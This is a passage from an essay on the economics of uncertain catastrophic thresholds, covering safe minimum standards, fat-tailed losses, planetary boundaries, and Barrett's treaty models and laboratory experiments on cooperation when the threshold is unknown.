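In Crépin and Nævdal's model, people still learn at once whether the stress has passed its threshold. Liski and Salanié removed that assumption, so their planner finds out only when the catastrophe happens. They use "legacy" to mean the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. Older models in effect assume a value for it. Some treat the catastrophe as bound to happen eventually, which implies a legacy of 100%, while models like Tsur and Zemel's treat every level reached so far as proven safe, which implies a legacy of zero.

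Suppose the ten parties jump from 100 to 125, so that the legacy starts at 25%. The table shows how the legacy falls as years pass without a catastrophe, assuming that a catastrophe already under way has the same chance of arriving every year.

| Average delay | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| 50 years | 25% | 21% | 18% |

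A recent, rapid rise has more consequences still to come than the same rise long ago, because they have had less time to appear. Two worlds at 426 parts per million could therefore need different policies if one got there faster.

The implications of a large legacy depend on whether lowering the total would reduce the loss. In the ten-party example it would not, because the loss is 500 whatever the total. If the parties came to believe that they had probably already crossed the threshold, they would do best to raise the total and take what gains they could. Liski and Salanié show that this fatalism can be the best policy in a wide class of problems. It resembles a result in Tsur and Zemel's survey that hazards nobody can influence act like extra impatience and favour using a resource faster.

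The advice reverses when a lower total would make the catastrophe much less harmful. Liski and Salanié's main illustration is an epidemic that might overwhelm the hospitals. Fewer infections would mean fewer deaths if the hospitals failed, so a large legacy calls for a strict lockdown at first. As weeks pass without a collapse, the legacy shrinks, and the best policy lets infections rise again, eventually to at least the level at which the lockdown began. The legacy affects how strict the lockdown is, but not the long-run level of infections. With carbon budgets, the corresponding policy would be to cut emissions sharply at once, leave the budget untouched for a while and use it later. A party that stops may therefore have a good reason to resume, which it could not have if learning were instant.

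The fatalistic result is valid for a single threshold, but it is poor advice about the climate because the climate has several. A government that believed it had doomed one ice sheet would still have other ice sheets, forests and coral reefs to protect. In Lemoine and Traeger's model with three tipping points, crossing one can change the chance of crossing the next.

### When optimisation itself says never cross

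Economists had long regarded safe minimum standards as foreign to their methods. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, looked for conditions under which ordinary welfare maximisation would produce one. They start from the level at which a catastrophe first becomes possible, which is 100 in the ten-party example. In their model, a catastrophe can happen in any year spent above that level, and it becomes more likely the further the level is exceeded.

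They found that whether to stop at the edge depends on how steeply the risk begins there, not on how fast it climbs further out. If the risk begins steeply enough and the loss is large enough, the best policy is to go up to the edge and stay there.

The single-choice version of the ten-party example is similar. With falling gains, once the total reaches 100, the next unit is worth 6 and adds one percentage point of risk. The best limit is therefore 100 whenever the loss from crossing the threshold would be 600 or more. The parties don't need to know the exact loss, since 600, 6,000 and 6 million all lead to the same limit. They don't need the exact odds either. Knowing that the next unit adds at least half a percentage point of risk and that the loss would be at least 1,200 is enough to reject that unit.

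The result also helps specify when Bishop's exception for intolerable costs applies. Margolis and Nævdal rearrange their condition to compare the cost of keeping the standard with the minimum expected damage from a small step beyond it. If keeping the standard costs more than that minimum, the cost may be too high. This test is more definite than leaving the matter to moral debate, although it includes only the costs in their model. The condition also holds when there is a background risk that people cannot control, such as the chance that a rare species dies out from natural causes. The standard is then no longer perfectly safe, but it still marks the point at which people should stop adding to the danger.

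The conclusion changes if the risk rises gradually from almost zero. Suppose a threshold just above 100 is almost impossible, and the likelihood rises steadily up to 150 and then falls to zero at 200. The first step past 100 then carries almost no risk, so some risk is worth taking however large the loss. A loss of 6,000 gives a limit a little above 102, and a loss of 60,000 gives about 100.25. Both limits are close enough to 100 that the standard remains a good rule of thumb even where it isn't strictly optimal. Margolis and Nævdal make a similar point, adding that the research needed to find the exact optimum might cost more than it would gain.

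A larger difficulty is knowing how the risk begins. The edge is the lowest value that anyone still considers possible for the threshold, so the evidence is least likely to be good there. If scientists describe their uncertainty with a bell curve, as the fisheries managers did, there is no edge, because the probability keeps shrinking at lower values without reaching zero. The calculation then never identifies a level at which risk starts.

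### Losses too large to average

The formula also requires an average loss. In the example with falling gains, it makes no difference whether the loss from a crossing is exactly 500 or equally likely to be 200 or 800, because the average is the same. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate losses may have no usable average.

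He was concerned about fat tails, distributions in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose a crossing has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a loss of 250, a 1 in 4 chance of 500, a 1 in 8 chance of 1,000 and so on, with the loss doubling each time the chance halves. Each possibility adds 125 to the average loss, and the list never ends, so the average is infinite. The ten parties should therefore refuse any chance of crossing.

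Weitzman's argument holds even though nobody can lose more than everything, because it concerns welfare rather than money. In the formula that economists commonly use, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach destitution. He argued that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so their probability distribution for it has a fat tail. Together, these assumptions imply that people today should be willing to give up almost everything they have for a little more security in the worst futures. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem", but he did not think that societies should actually make that sacrifice. He concluded that any finite answer depends on how the analyst bounds the worst case, which is usually a technical choice that readers never see.

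The ten-party example shows how much the bound can matter. If the parties decide that no loss could exceed 1,000 and give all the remaining probability to that figure, the average is 500 and the limit is 125. If they instead allow only a 1 in 8 chance of a loss of 2,000, the average rises to 625 and the limit falls to 100.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate economics, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and the measure of welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend nearly all its income to remove a tiny chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid, and no society behaves like that. Nordhaus also stressed that people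 can learn and change course. In his own model, ruin occurred only when a very sensitive climate, very steep damage and a failure of policy came together.

Nordhaus was right that an infinite answer comes more from the welfare formula than from the climate. His point about changing course is weaker because it depends on bad news arriving in time to act on, and a long delay between crossing the threshold and the resulting damage could prevent that. Weitzman's more modest claim still holds. When rare disasters make up much of the expected loss, the limit depends on the part of the distribution that scientists know least about, and an analyst who leaves those disasters out will get a precise limit that is too high.

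### Planetary boundaries in the language of welfare

In *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries*, Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues (2023), including Johan Rockström himself, tried to combine the economists' approach with the planetary boundaries approach, which had seemed opposed to it. They accept that a perfect cost-benefit analysis could deal with tipping points and every other complication. But the analyses that economists can actually carry out include only measured damage and estimated odds. These analyses count potential catastrophes that haven't been quantified as zero, so they tend to allow too much pollution.

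Their remedy is to balance costs and benefits only up to an outer limit. They place it at the start of the "domain of ambiguity", the range where a catastrophe has a real but unknown chance of occurring. If crossing a known tipping point would by itself carry the system into that range, the limit has to be at the tipping point instead. Below the limit, society weighs gains against ordinary damage and may find it best to stop earlier. A planner who cares only about meeting the limit at the lowest cost can leave much of the effort until later, but one who also counts the ordinary damage will start with a higher tax and cut pollution sooner.

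Sureth and colleagues do not treat the limit as absolute. They propose comparing welfare with and without it and calling the difference the cost of precaution. In the ten-party example with falling gains, the best limit based on the known numbers is 125, with an expected result of 812.5. A limit of 100 gives 800, so the cost of precaution is 12.5. An analyst who counted only the lost gains and not the avoided damage would put the cost at 137.5, eleven times as much. Even 12.5 may be too high, because the calculation leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has been able to quantify.

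This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to exceed the limit, who must show that keeping to it would be excessively expensive. But Sureth and colleagues concede that economics cannot determine how much is excessive, since nobody can measure what a society would pay to stay out of a range it doesn't understand, so they leave that decision to politics. Their scheme is therefore close to a safe minimum standard with better accounting, and it has the same weakness. The weakness is harder to hide, though, because a government that calls a cost intolerable has to state how large it is.

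Sureth and colleagues also express a planetary boundary as the expected tipping point, measured through an observable indicator, minus a risk premium that grows with society's aversion to risk and with measurement error. In the ten-party example, a boundary of 100 corresponds to an expected threshold of 150 and a premium of 50. For carbon dioxide, if the expected threshold is taken to be the middle of the original zone, 450 parts per million, the boundary of 350 corresponds to a premium of 100. The formula separates the scientific estimate from the attitude to risk, whereas choosing "the lower end of the zone" combines them. They give no method for choosing the premium, however, so its size remains a matter of judgement.

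They expect scientists to revise the boundary as they learn how the system responds, which they describe as a cautious way to approach the true tipping point. This is reasonable when the new evidence comes from better measurements or models, but riskier when the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet, because the damage may be delayed.

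## The view that fear of an uncertain threshold cannot hold a shared limit

Balancing expected costs gives the ten parties a limit only if a single planner can choose for all of them, and usually nobody can. Countries sharing an atmosphere, fleets sharing a fishery and competing AI developers each decide for themselves, and each may gain by exceeding its share of the limit. The economist Scott Barrett (2013) argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of a threshold can keep such parties within a limit if they know where the threshold is, but usually not if they don't.

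### When everyone knows the threshold

Free riding means benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any. Suppose the ten parties know that the threshold is 150 and agree to take 15 units each. A party that takes 30 pushes the total to 165, so it gets 30 − 50 = −20 instead of 15. Taking one extra unit is even worse, because it also crosses the threshold and leaves the party with 16 − 50 = −34. Nobody can free ride profitably, so the limit holds without police or courts.

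The shared limit holds only if each party expects the others to keep to it. If the other nine take 30 each, the total is at least 270 whatever the tenth does, so the tenth may as well take 30 too. The two stable outcomes are therefore one in which each party gets 15 and one in which each gets −20. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do its share provided the others do theirs. Treaties are a good way to solve such games because everyone can learn from them which outcome to expect.

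A party that refuses to sign can't exploit the others either. The nine members could share the whole 150, or about 16.7 each. The outsider would then do best by taking nothing, because it would lose 50 and gain at most 30 from any activity. Refusing to sign would therefore leave it with 0 instead of 15. This assumes that the members can commit before the outsider chooses. Barrett defends the assumption by pointing out that international law binds countries to the treaties they join but lets them decide whether to join.

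### When nobody knows it

Suppose again that the threshold lies anywhere from 100 to 200, and that the parties agree to stop at 100. One more unit adds 5 to the group's expected loss, but the party that takes it bears only 0.5 and keeps the whole gain of 1. That party therefore does best by taking all 20 of its remaining units, which raises its expected result from 10 to 20 and lowers that of each of the other nine from 10 to 0.

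The same reasoning applies to every party, whatever the others do, so all ten take 30, the total reaches 300, and each ends up with −20 instead of 10. The coordination game has become a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by not doing its share, but all are worse off when none of them does. Trust doesn't help, because a party that is certain the others will keep their promises still gains by breaking its own.

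The result depends on how wide the uncertainty is. If the range is *w* units wide, each extra unit brings its taker a gain of 1 and an average loss of 50/*w*, so the loss is larger than the gain when *w* is less than 50. The table shows what happens if the parties set the limit at the cautious end of the range and one of them breaks it.

| Threshold equally likely anywhere in | Width | Each party's share of the limit | Expected result of taking 30 instead | Does the limit hold? |
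| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 15 | −20 | Yes |
| 140–160 | 20 | 14 | −10 | Yes |
| 130–170 | 40 | 13 | 8.75 | Yes |
| 120–180 | 60 | 12 | 15 | No |
| 100–200 | 100 | 10 | 20 | No |

The dividing line is a width of 50. A planner who counted the loss to all ten parties would still want a limit at any width up to 500. Between 50 and 500, the parties agree that they need a limit, but each has a reason to break it.

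The dividing line depends on each party's loss rather than the total loss. If 100 parties shared the same total loss of 500, each would lose only 5, and the dividing line would fall to a width of 5. This makes a shared limit harder to hold for diffuse harms, which often have thousands of contributors who each bear a tiny part of the damage.

A limit is also easier to hold when the range of possible thresholds has sharp ends. Suppose instead that the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 10. A planner would stop at about 125, where the chance of crossing the threshold is below 1%. The ten parties could hold a limit only at about 138, where the chance is about 12%, because below that a party still gains by taking an extra unit. If the standard deviation were more than about 20, they couldn't hold any limit.

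Barrett applies this reasoning to Rockström and colleagues' range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Governments could sincerely agree that 350 is the right limit and still emit enough to pass 550. He thinks the same problem could arise with space debris, where one collision too many could set off a cascade of others, and with antibiotics, where heavy use beyond some level lets resistant bacteria take over.

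### The model with two technologies

The ten-party example leaves out the ordinary damage that each unit does even if the total never crosses a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg include this damage in a model of *N* identical countries that can cut emissions in two ways. Technology A costs *cA* per unit, but each country can cut only *qA* units with it. Technology B, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, costs more, at *cB* per unit. Each unit that any country cuts slows gradual warming, which benefits every country by *b*.

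They assume that *cB* > *bN* > *cA* > *b*, so technology A is worth using for the group but not for a country acting alone, and technology B is worth using only to avoid a catastrophe. Countries avoid the catastrophe, which would cost each of them *X*, if their combined cuts reach a threshold somewhere between *Qmin* and *Qmax*. The cautious end of the range is now *Qmax*, because larger cuts are safer.

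The group wants full safety if:

*X* ≥ (*cB* − *bN*) × (*Qmax* − *N* × *qA*) ÷ *N*

The second bracket is the number of expensive units that full safety requires, beyond what technology A can supply. Each unit costs *cB* but gives the group *bN* back through slower warming. Dividing by *N* gives the net cost to each country, which must not exceed the loss that country avoids.

Each country will do its part, provided the others do theirs, if:

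*X* ≥ (*cB* − *b*) × (*Qmax* − *Qmin*)

A country weighing its last expensive unit gets back only *b* from slower warming. The unit also reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 ÷ (*Qmax* − *Qmin*), and the country values that reduction at *X* times as much. Rearranging the condition gives the dividing line, the greatest width of uncertainty at which the countries can hold the limit:

dividing line = *X* ÷ (*cB* − *b*)

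In the ten-party example, *X* is 50, giving up a unit costs 1 and there is no gradual harm, so the line is at 50 ÷ (1 − 0) = 50. Barrett and Dannenberg use ten countries that each stand to lose €15. Each country can give up as many as 10 units at €0.10 each and further units at €1 each, and every unit given up brings a benefit of €0.05. Their line is therefore at 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8. A threshold known to lie between 145 and 155, a range of 10, should be safe from free riding, while one between 140 and 160, a range of 20, should not. They tested this prediction in the laboratory. The group would want full safety in both cases, since the first condition holds with these numbers for any *Qmax* up to 400.

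When the range is very narrow, a country also has to consider making no cuts at all. With a known threshold of 150, cutting nothing instead of 15 units would save it €5.25, so a loss of €15 is enough to deter the country.

Gradual harm can make a shared limit harder to hold even when the threshold is known. In an example from Barrett's 2013 paper, 20 countries must cut 600 units between them, and each further unit costs a country more than the last. The group would want to avoid the catastrophe if it cost each country at least 50. But a single country will do its part only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5, because a free rider still benefits from the slower warming that the others' cuts bring about. The ten-party example has no gradual harm, so with a known threshold, a loss of more than 15 each makes the limit worthwhile both for the group and for each party.

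Barrett's 2013 paper probably overstates the damage done by a little uncertainty. If the threshold in the 20-country example lies between 590 and 610, his table shows that a country will do its part only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 8,703. Applying the model to one country's choice gives a figure of only 590, because the country's last unit costs it 30.5, slows warming by an amount worth 1 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in twenty. With a range of 550 to 650, the same calculation gives 3,150, while the group would want full safety at a loss of only 78. Uncertainty is therefore very damaging only when it is wide, which fits the later model with a dividing line.

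A smaller treaty can sometimes survive beyond the line. Suppose six of the ten parties agree to take nothing while the other four take 30 each. The total is 120, the chance of crossing the threshold is 20%, and each member's expected payoff is −10. If one member left, the remaining five would do better to give up, and everybody would end up at −20. This threat keeps the six together, but the four free riders get 20 each, and few governments would accept such terms for long. Barrett examines a similar threat in a version of his 20-country example with a known threshold of 4,000. Coordination alone is not enough in that example if each country would lose between 16,200 and about 19,800 in the catastrophe, and the threat works only for losses between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5.

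### Why uncertainty about the loss matters less

If each party might lose either 20 or 80 from crossing the threshold, with equal chances, the average loss is still 50, so a party that defects at a known threshold of 150 still expects −20. With an unknown threshold, a party that takes an extra unit still loses 0.5 on average, so the dividing line is still 50. Barrett finds the same in his model, where the average loss replaces the known one.

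A known threshold concentrates the whole loss on a single unit. Whoever takes the unit that pushes the total past 150 loses 50 on average, even if the exact loss is uncertain. An unknown threshold spreads the same expected loss over 100 units, so the expected loss from each one is small enough that it is still worth taking. Barrett's example of a known threshold with an unknown impact is the millennium bug. Everyone knew when computers might fail, but not how bad the failures would be.

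This result assumes that the parties care only about averages. If they dislike risk enough to treat a loss of 50 as 60, the dividing line rises from 50 to 60, so risk aversion helps only somewhat. Weitzman's assumptions about catastrophic losses would change the result much more. Barrett notes that if the expected loss were infinite, each country would want to cut emissions as fast as it could whether or not others did, and nobody would need a treaty. He rules out that case by assuming losses are finite.

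Ambiguity could also help hold the limit. A party that knows only the threshold's range and follows the maximin rule would keep to the limit, because taking 10 units guarantees it 10 if the others keep to their shares, while taking 11 might leave it with −39. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, cites a model by Aflaki in which more uncertainty increases the use of a shared resource but more ambiguity may reduce it. But any party that assigns probabilities to the threshold has the usual reason to exceed its share, so the limit is safe only if every party is this cautious.

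### Making restraint pay whatever nature does

Barrett jokes that countries could solve the problem by building a doomsday machine that would trigger a catastrophe at a known concentration of greenhouse gases, replacing an uncertain threshold with a certain one. He seriously proposes attaching a penalty or reward to each country's conduct, so that keeping to the limit is in its interest wherever the threshold lies.

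Suppose the ten parties agree to take 10 units each and to stop trading with anyone who takes more. An offender loses 2 for each trading partner who leaves. If the other nine comply, a party that takes more still gains 10 on average but loses 18 in trade. A party does better by complying if at least six of the others comply, but worse if four or fewer do. The parties are back in a coordination game, where the width of the uncertainty no longer determines whether the limit can hold, though enough parties must still join at the start.

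The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked partly in this way. UNEP's *Article 4* contains the original trade rules, which required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993 the rules also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members. The treaty provided for a later ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, and amendments extended the import bans to more groups of chemicals.

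The policy researcher Duncan Brack notes that a non-member could avoid the trade restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership. The restrictions were meant to draw countries into the treaty and to stop factories from moving outside it, and Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. An OECD study written when 163 countries had ratified the treaty describes its use of trade restrictions as novel, but also lists other innovations, including a financing mechanism and a procedure for tightening the controls over time. The treaty's success is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions can be part of a working agreement, but weak evidence of how much they achieve alone.

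Technical standards can have a similar effect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives the example of oil tankers, which used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and then pump the oily water out at sea. Limits on these discharges were hard to enforce because few people see what a ship does in mid-ocean. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, also set equipment standards that inspectors could check in port, including separate seawater tanks on large new tankers. Each shipowner gains more by meeting the standard as more countries adopt it, because a tanker without the equipment loses little value if one port in ten turns it away but is nearly worthless if nine in ten do.

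Neither method transfers easily to every harm. Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so an offender may doubt that those countries will follow through. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. The ozone treaty covered a limited set of chemicals, whereas making and moving almost anything emits carbon dioxide. He recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argued that linking trade to a problem like climate change creates at best a coordination game, in which countries can still end up with the worse of two outcomes.

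### When wider uncertainty increases restraint

Other theorists are more hopeful. McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, found that wider uncertainty can raise contributions to a shared project if the project is valuable enough. A 2004 version of the paper describes neighbours who don't know how many of them must write to City Hall to get a traffic signal. Writing is worthwhile if the chance that a neighbour's letter is decisive is at least the cost of writing divided by the value of the signal.

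Suppose there are five neighbours, and the number of letters needed is 3 on average. The table shows the largest number of neighbours who will write.

| Value of the signal to each neighbour | Exactly 3 needed | 2 to 4 needed, equally likely | 1 to 5 needed, equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the cost of writing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times the cost | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 times the cost | 3 | 4 | 5 |

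In the middle row, a fourth neighbour writes when there is a little uncertainty, because there is a 1 in 3 chance that City Hall will want four letters. With more uncertainty, that chance falls to 1 in 5, which is too low to justify the effort, so nobody writes.

This supports Barrett's conclusion more than it contradicts it. The rule about making the difference has the same form as the dividing line, and the ten parties show the same pattern. When the threshold changes from exactly 150 to somewhere between 130 and 170, the limit they can hold falls from 15 units each to 13. Once the range is wider than 50, they can't hold a limit at all. The disagreement is about which side of the line real cases fall on. Cooperation may well survive among a few neighbours who badly want a traffic signal, but it is much less likely to survive when each country's emissions barely change the chance of a catastrophe.

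### When the parties choose every year

Barrett's model compresses perhaps a century of decisions into a single choice. Diekert instead lets the parties choose repeatedly. They start from a total they know is safe and can learn more about the threshold only by going higher. If they cross it, they find out at once and lose all future benefits. If they don't, they share the new safe total equally from then on.

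Diekert finds that parties can hold a shared limit even when they don't know where the threshold is. If the total known to be safe is valuable enough, they stay at it. Otherwise they raise it once and, if that doesn't cross the threshold, never raise it again. But it is also always possible that they all take as much as they can, because each will do so if it expects the others to.

The ten-party example needs two changes to fit his model. The parties choose every year, starting from 100 units, and crossing the threshold wipes out all gains from the next year onwards. The table shows the best outcome they can sustain, depending on how patient they are.

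| How much less next year's gains count | Total a planner would choose | Total the ten parties can hold | Chance of crossing on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100.5 | 105 | 5% |
| 5% | 103 | 126 | 26% |
| 10% | 106 | 156 | 56% |
| 20% | 113 | None | 100% |

Patient parties choose almost what the planner would. Impatient parties start with a large gamble, and very impatient ones are certain to cross the threshold. Adding parties usually makes the gamble larger, because each party keeps its own extra gain for the first year while all of them share the risk.

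The result differs from Barrett's mainly because a party that exceeds the limit keeps the full gain for only a year. Suppose ten parties have safely reached 130 units, so that each gets 13 a year, and each year's gains count for 5% less than the previous year's. A party that takes one more unit gets 1 this year. If the unit proves safe, all ten share it from then on and the party gets only 0.1 a year, so the unit is worth just under 3 to it in total. Taking the unit also carries a 1 in 70 chance of losing future gains worth 247, an expected loss of about 3.5, so the party holds back. If it could keep the whole unit every year, the unit would be worth about 20 and the limit would fail. In Barrett's model, where the parties choose only once, the gain from exceeding the limit lasts as long as the loss.

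Fleets that renegotiate their catch limits every year are therefore closer to Diekert's model, as long as a fleet that overfishes doesn't get a larger share the next year. A country that builds coal plants and runs them for decades is closer to Barrett's, as is any party that can turn an early overshoot into a permanent advantage over its rivals.

Diekert also considers the case where the effects of crossing the threshold appear only later. The parties still raise the total at most once. But their earlier choices make the future less valuable to them, so they behave like less patient parties, who take a larger gamble or abandon the limit.

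## Whether uncertainty about the threshold really breaks cooperation

Barrett's model predicts that the ten parties will abandon a shared limit once the possible thresholds span more than 50 units. It assumes that each party acts in its own interest and calculates correctly, and real people often do neither. Researchers have therefore asked groups of people to avoid a threshold together, sometimes without telling them where it was, and paid them according to the result.

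### A game with a known threshold

Many of these experiments build on a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and then all of them see what the others gave. If the account holds less than €120 at the end, the players may lose whatever they have left. Players who split the €120 equally would each give €2 a round.

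Players in Milinski's experiment knew that the threshold was €120. The experiment varied the chance that they would lose their money if their group missed it. Half of the groups reached the threshold when that chance was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

Giving up makes sense when the risk of losing the money is 10%. A player who pays nothing keeps €40 nine times out of ten, or €36 on average, while a player who pays a fair share keeps only €20. When the risk is 90%, a player who pays nothing keeps €4 on average, yet half of the groups still failed. So knowing the threshold is not always enough to make groups cooperate, at least when players can't talk to each other.

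### When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200

For their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, put them in groups of ten, and let them communicate. The game is close to the reverse of the ten-party example, because the students avoided a catastrophe by giving up enough poker chips rather than by keeping a total low.

The stakes were the same as in their model. Each student could contribute ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, and each player lost €15 if the group contributed too few.

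The students first played five practice rounds, with new groups each time. Before the real decision, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set its value after everyone had chosen.

| What the players did not know | Average proposed total | Average pledge, times ten | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe |
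| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two failures, one player gave far less than pledged. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups had no chance of avoiding it. The other four faced a risk of at least 80%, and all four suffered catastrophe when the wheel was spun.

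The students with an unknown threshold seem to have understood the danger. They proposed and pledged more than the students who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much. When only the threshold was unknown, 82% of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was known. Their questionnaire answers suggest they made proposals and pledges mainly to persuade others to contribute. This is how people would behave in a prisoners' dilemma.

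The average of 77 chips is well above the model's prediction of zero, but it gave no protection from the catastrophe because the threshold could not be below 100. About two-thirds of the students with an unknown threshold gave either nothing or exactly their ten cheap chips. Each player would have earned €10 from the game if all ten in a group had given 20 chips, but roughly nothing if all had given ten.

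### Ten chips wide or twenty

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested whether cooperation fails suddenly at their predicted dividing line, where the range of possible thresholds is 15.8 chips wide. They kept the middle of the range at 150 and varied its width.

| Threshold | Width | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
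| Exactly 150 | 0 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that were not certain of success had a 30% to 80% chance of it. In the third row, the most generous group gave 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold, so all ten groups were certain to fail.

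The difference in incentives between these two rows is small. Suppose the threshold lies between 140 and 160 and everyone else gives 16 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, loses €0.05 of the shared benefit and takes on added risk worth €0.75, for a gain of €0.20. With a range of 145 to 155, the added risk is worth €1.50, so holding back a chip costs €0.55. All ten groups failed when players could gain €0.20 by holding back a chip, which is good evidence for the model.

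The evidence doesn't show the exact width at which cooperation breaks down, though. The experiment tested widths of 10 and 20 and nothing in between, so it could be 12 or 19. Behaviour also changed less abruptly than the success rate. Average contributions fell by about a quarter between the second and third rows, and a third of the players in the third row still gave their full 16 chips. The success rate fell to zero because a group gets no protection until it reaches the bottom of the range.

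The experiment also overlaps with the first one, so it is only partly independent evidence. The top and bottom rows show the same groups as in 2012, and only 300 of the 500 students were new.

### An uncertain threshold or none at all

Even an uncertain threshold may be better for cooperation than no threshold. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared the two using the same chips and prices. Groups with no threshold gave 49 chips on average, groups with a threshold between 100 and 200 gave 77, and groups with a known threshold gave 151. The last two figures match the 2012 results, so they appear to come from the same groups.

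Selfish players would give nothing in either of the first two versions. The students gave more when there was a threshold, perhaps because they had more to lose. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that climate negotiators were right to talk about "dangerous" change, because this probably increased efforts to cut emissions. But they also conclude that the extra effort only slows gradual warming and won't prevent a catastrophe.

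The conclusion is right for this game, but it depends on the range of possible thresholds starting at 100. If the threshold could have been as low as 50, contributing 77 would have given the group some chance of escape, while contributing 49 would have given it none.

In their 2012 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg argue that governments have behaved like the students in their experiment, since they agreed to hold warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it. But groups that played without a threshold, in an ordinary prisoners' dilemma, also broke their promises. They proposed 116 chips, pledged about 110 and gave 49. The gap between climate goals and climate action is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty about a threshold caused it.

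### When every contribution might help

Groups do better when the range of possible thresholds starts at zero, because even a small contribution might then be enough. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared known and unknown odds in a version of Milinski's game with 180 students. Some groups knew the threshold was €120, while for the others it lay between €0 and €240. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold.

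| Threshold | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest group | Groups that gave at least €100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known (€120) | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown, with equal odds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 |
| Unknown, with unknown odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 |

A planner acting for the whole group would have recommended the fall from €121 to €101, so the fall itself was not a failure to cooperate. The more the players have paid in, the less they have left to protect, so with equal odds the group's expected earnings are highest at a contribution of €100. Selfish players would have stopped at €40 or less. On average, the groups with equal odds came close to the best they could do together, although some fell far short. Uncertainty still reduced what each player could earn, from €20 when the threshold was known to an average of €12 at the ideal contribution.

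Contributions were lowest when the odds were unknown too, though nobody could calculate an ideal contribution to compare them with in this version. Another experiment suggests that even vaguer information does little further harm to cooperation. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that also knew its range.

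Some of the groups that faced unknown odds did well, and first-round contributions were a good predictor of which ones. The group that eventually gave €118 started with €14, while the group that gave €26 started with €6. Across the ten groups, the correlation between first-round and later contributions was 0.78. The totals that players proposed beforehand were a much poorer predictor. Dannenberg and colleagues argue that early payments reassure others because they cost something. Among the players with unknown odds, 40% said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

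The correlation between a good start and a good finish supports the idea that parties should make early, visible and evenly shared cuts rather than announce ambitious targets. However, it doesn't show that a good start causes a good finish, because a group with generous members will give more in the first round and in later ones. An experimenter could test for causation by planting scripted players who give a lot at the start in some groups and little in others.

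### The same danger described in two ways

An experiment at Colorado State University tested whether the description of a threshold matters when the incentives stay the same. The 378 students were in groups of six, with $40 each on average, and each group played three times. Some groups had a known target of $120, and their chance of losing everything fell steadily from 100% if they gave nothing to zero at the target. Other groups were certain to lose everything if they gave less than a threshold that was equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $120. A group that gave $60 had a 50% chance of losing everything under either description.

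Players nevertheless gave more when they had a fixed target. Groups reached $120 in 27 of 69 games with the target and in none of 60 with the unknown threshold. This is encouraging for planetary boundaries and similar limits because it suggests that a definite number can attract more effort than a range, even when the underlying danger is the same. But targets don't always work, since the Magdeburg groups proposed their own and then ignored them.

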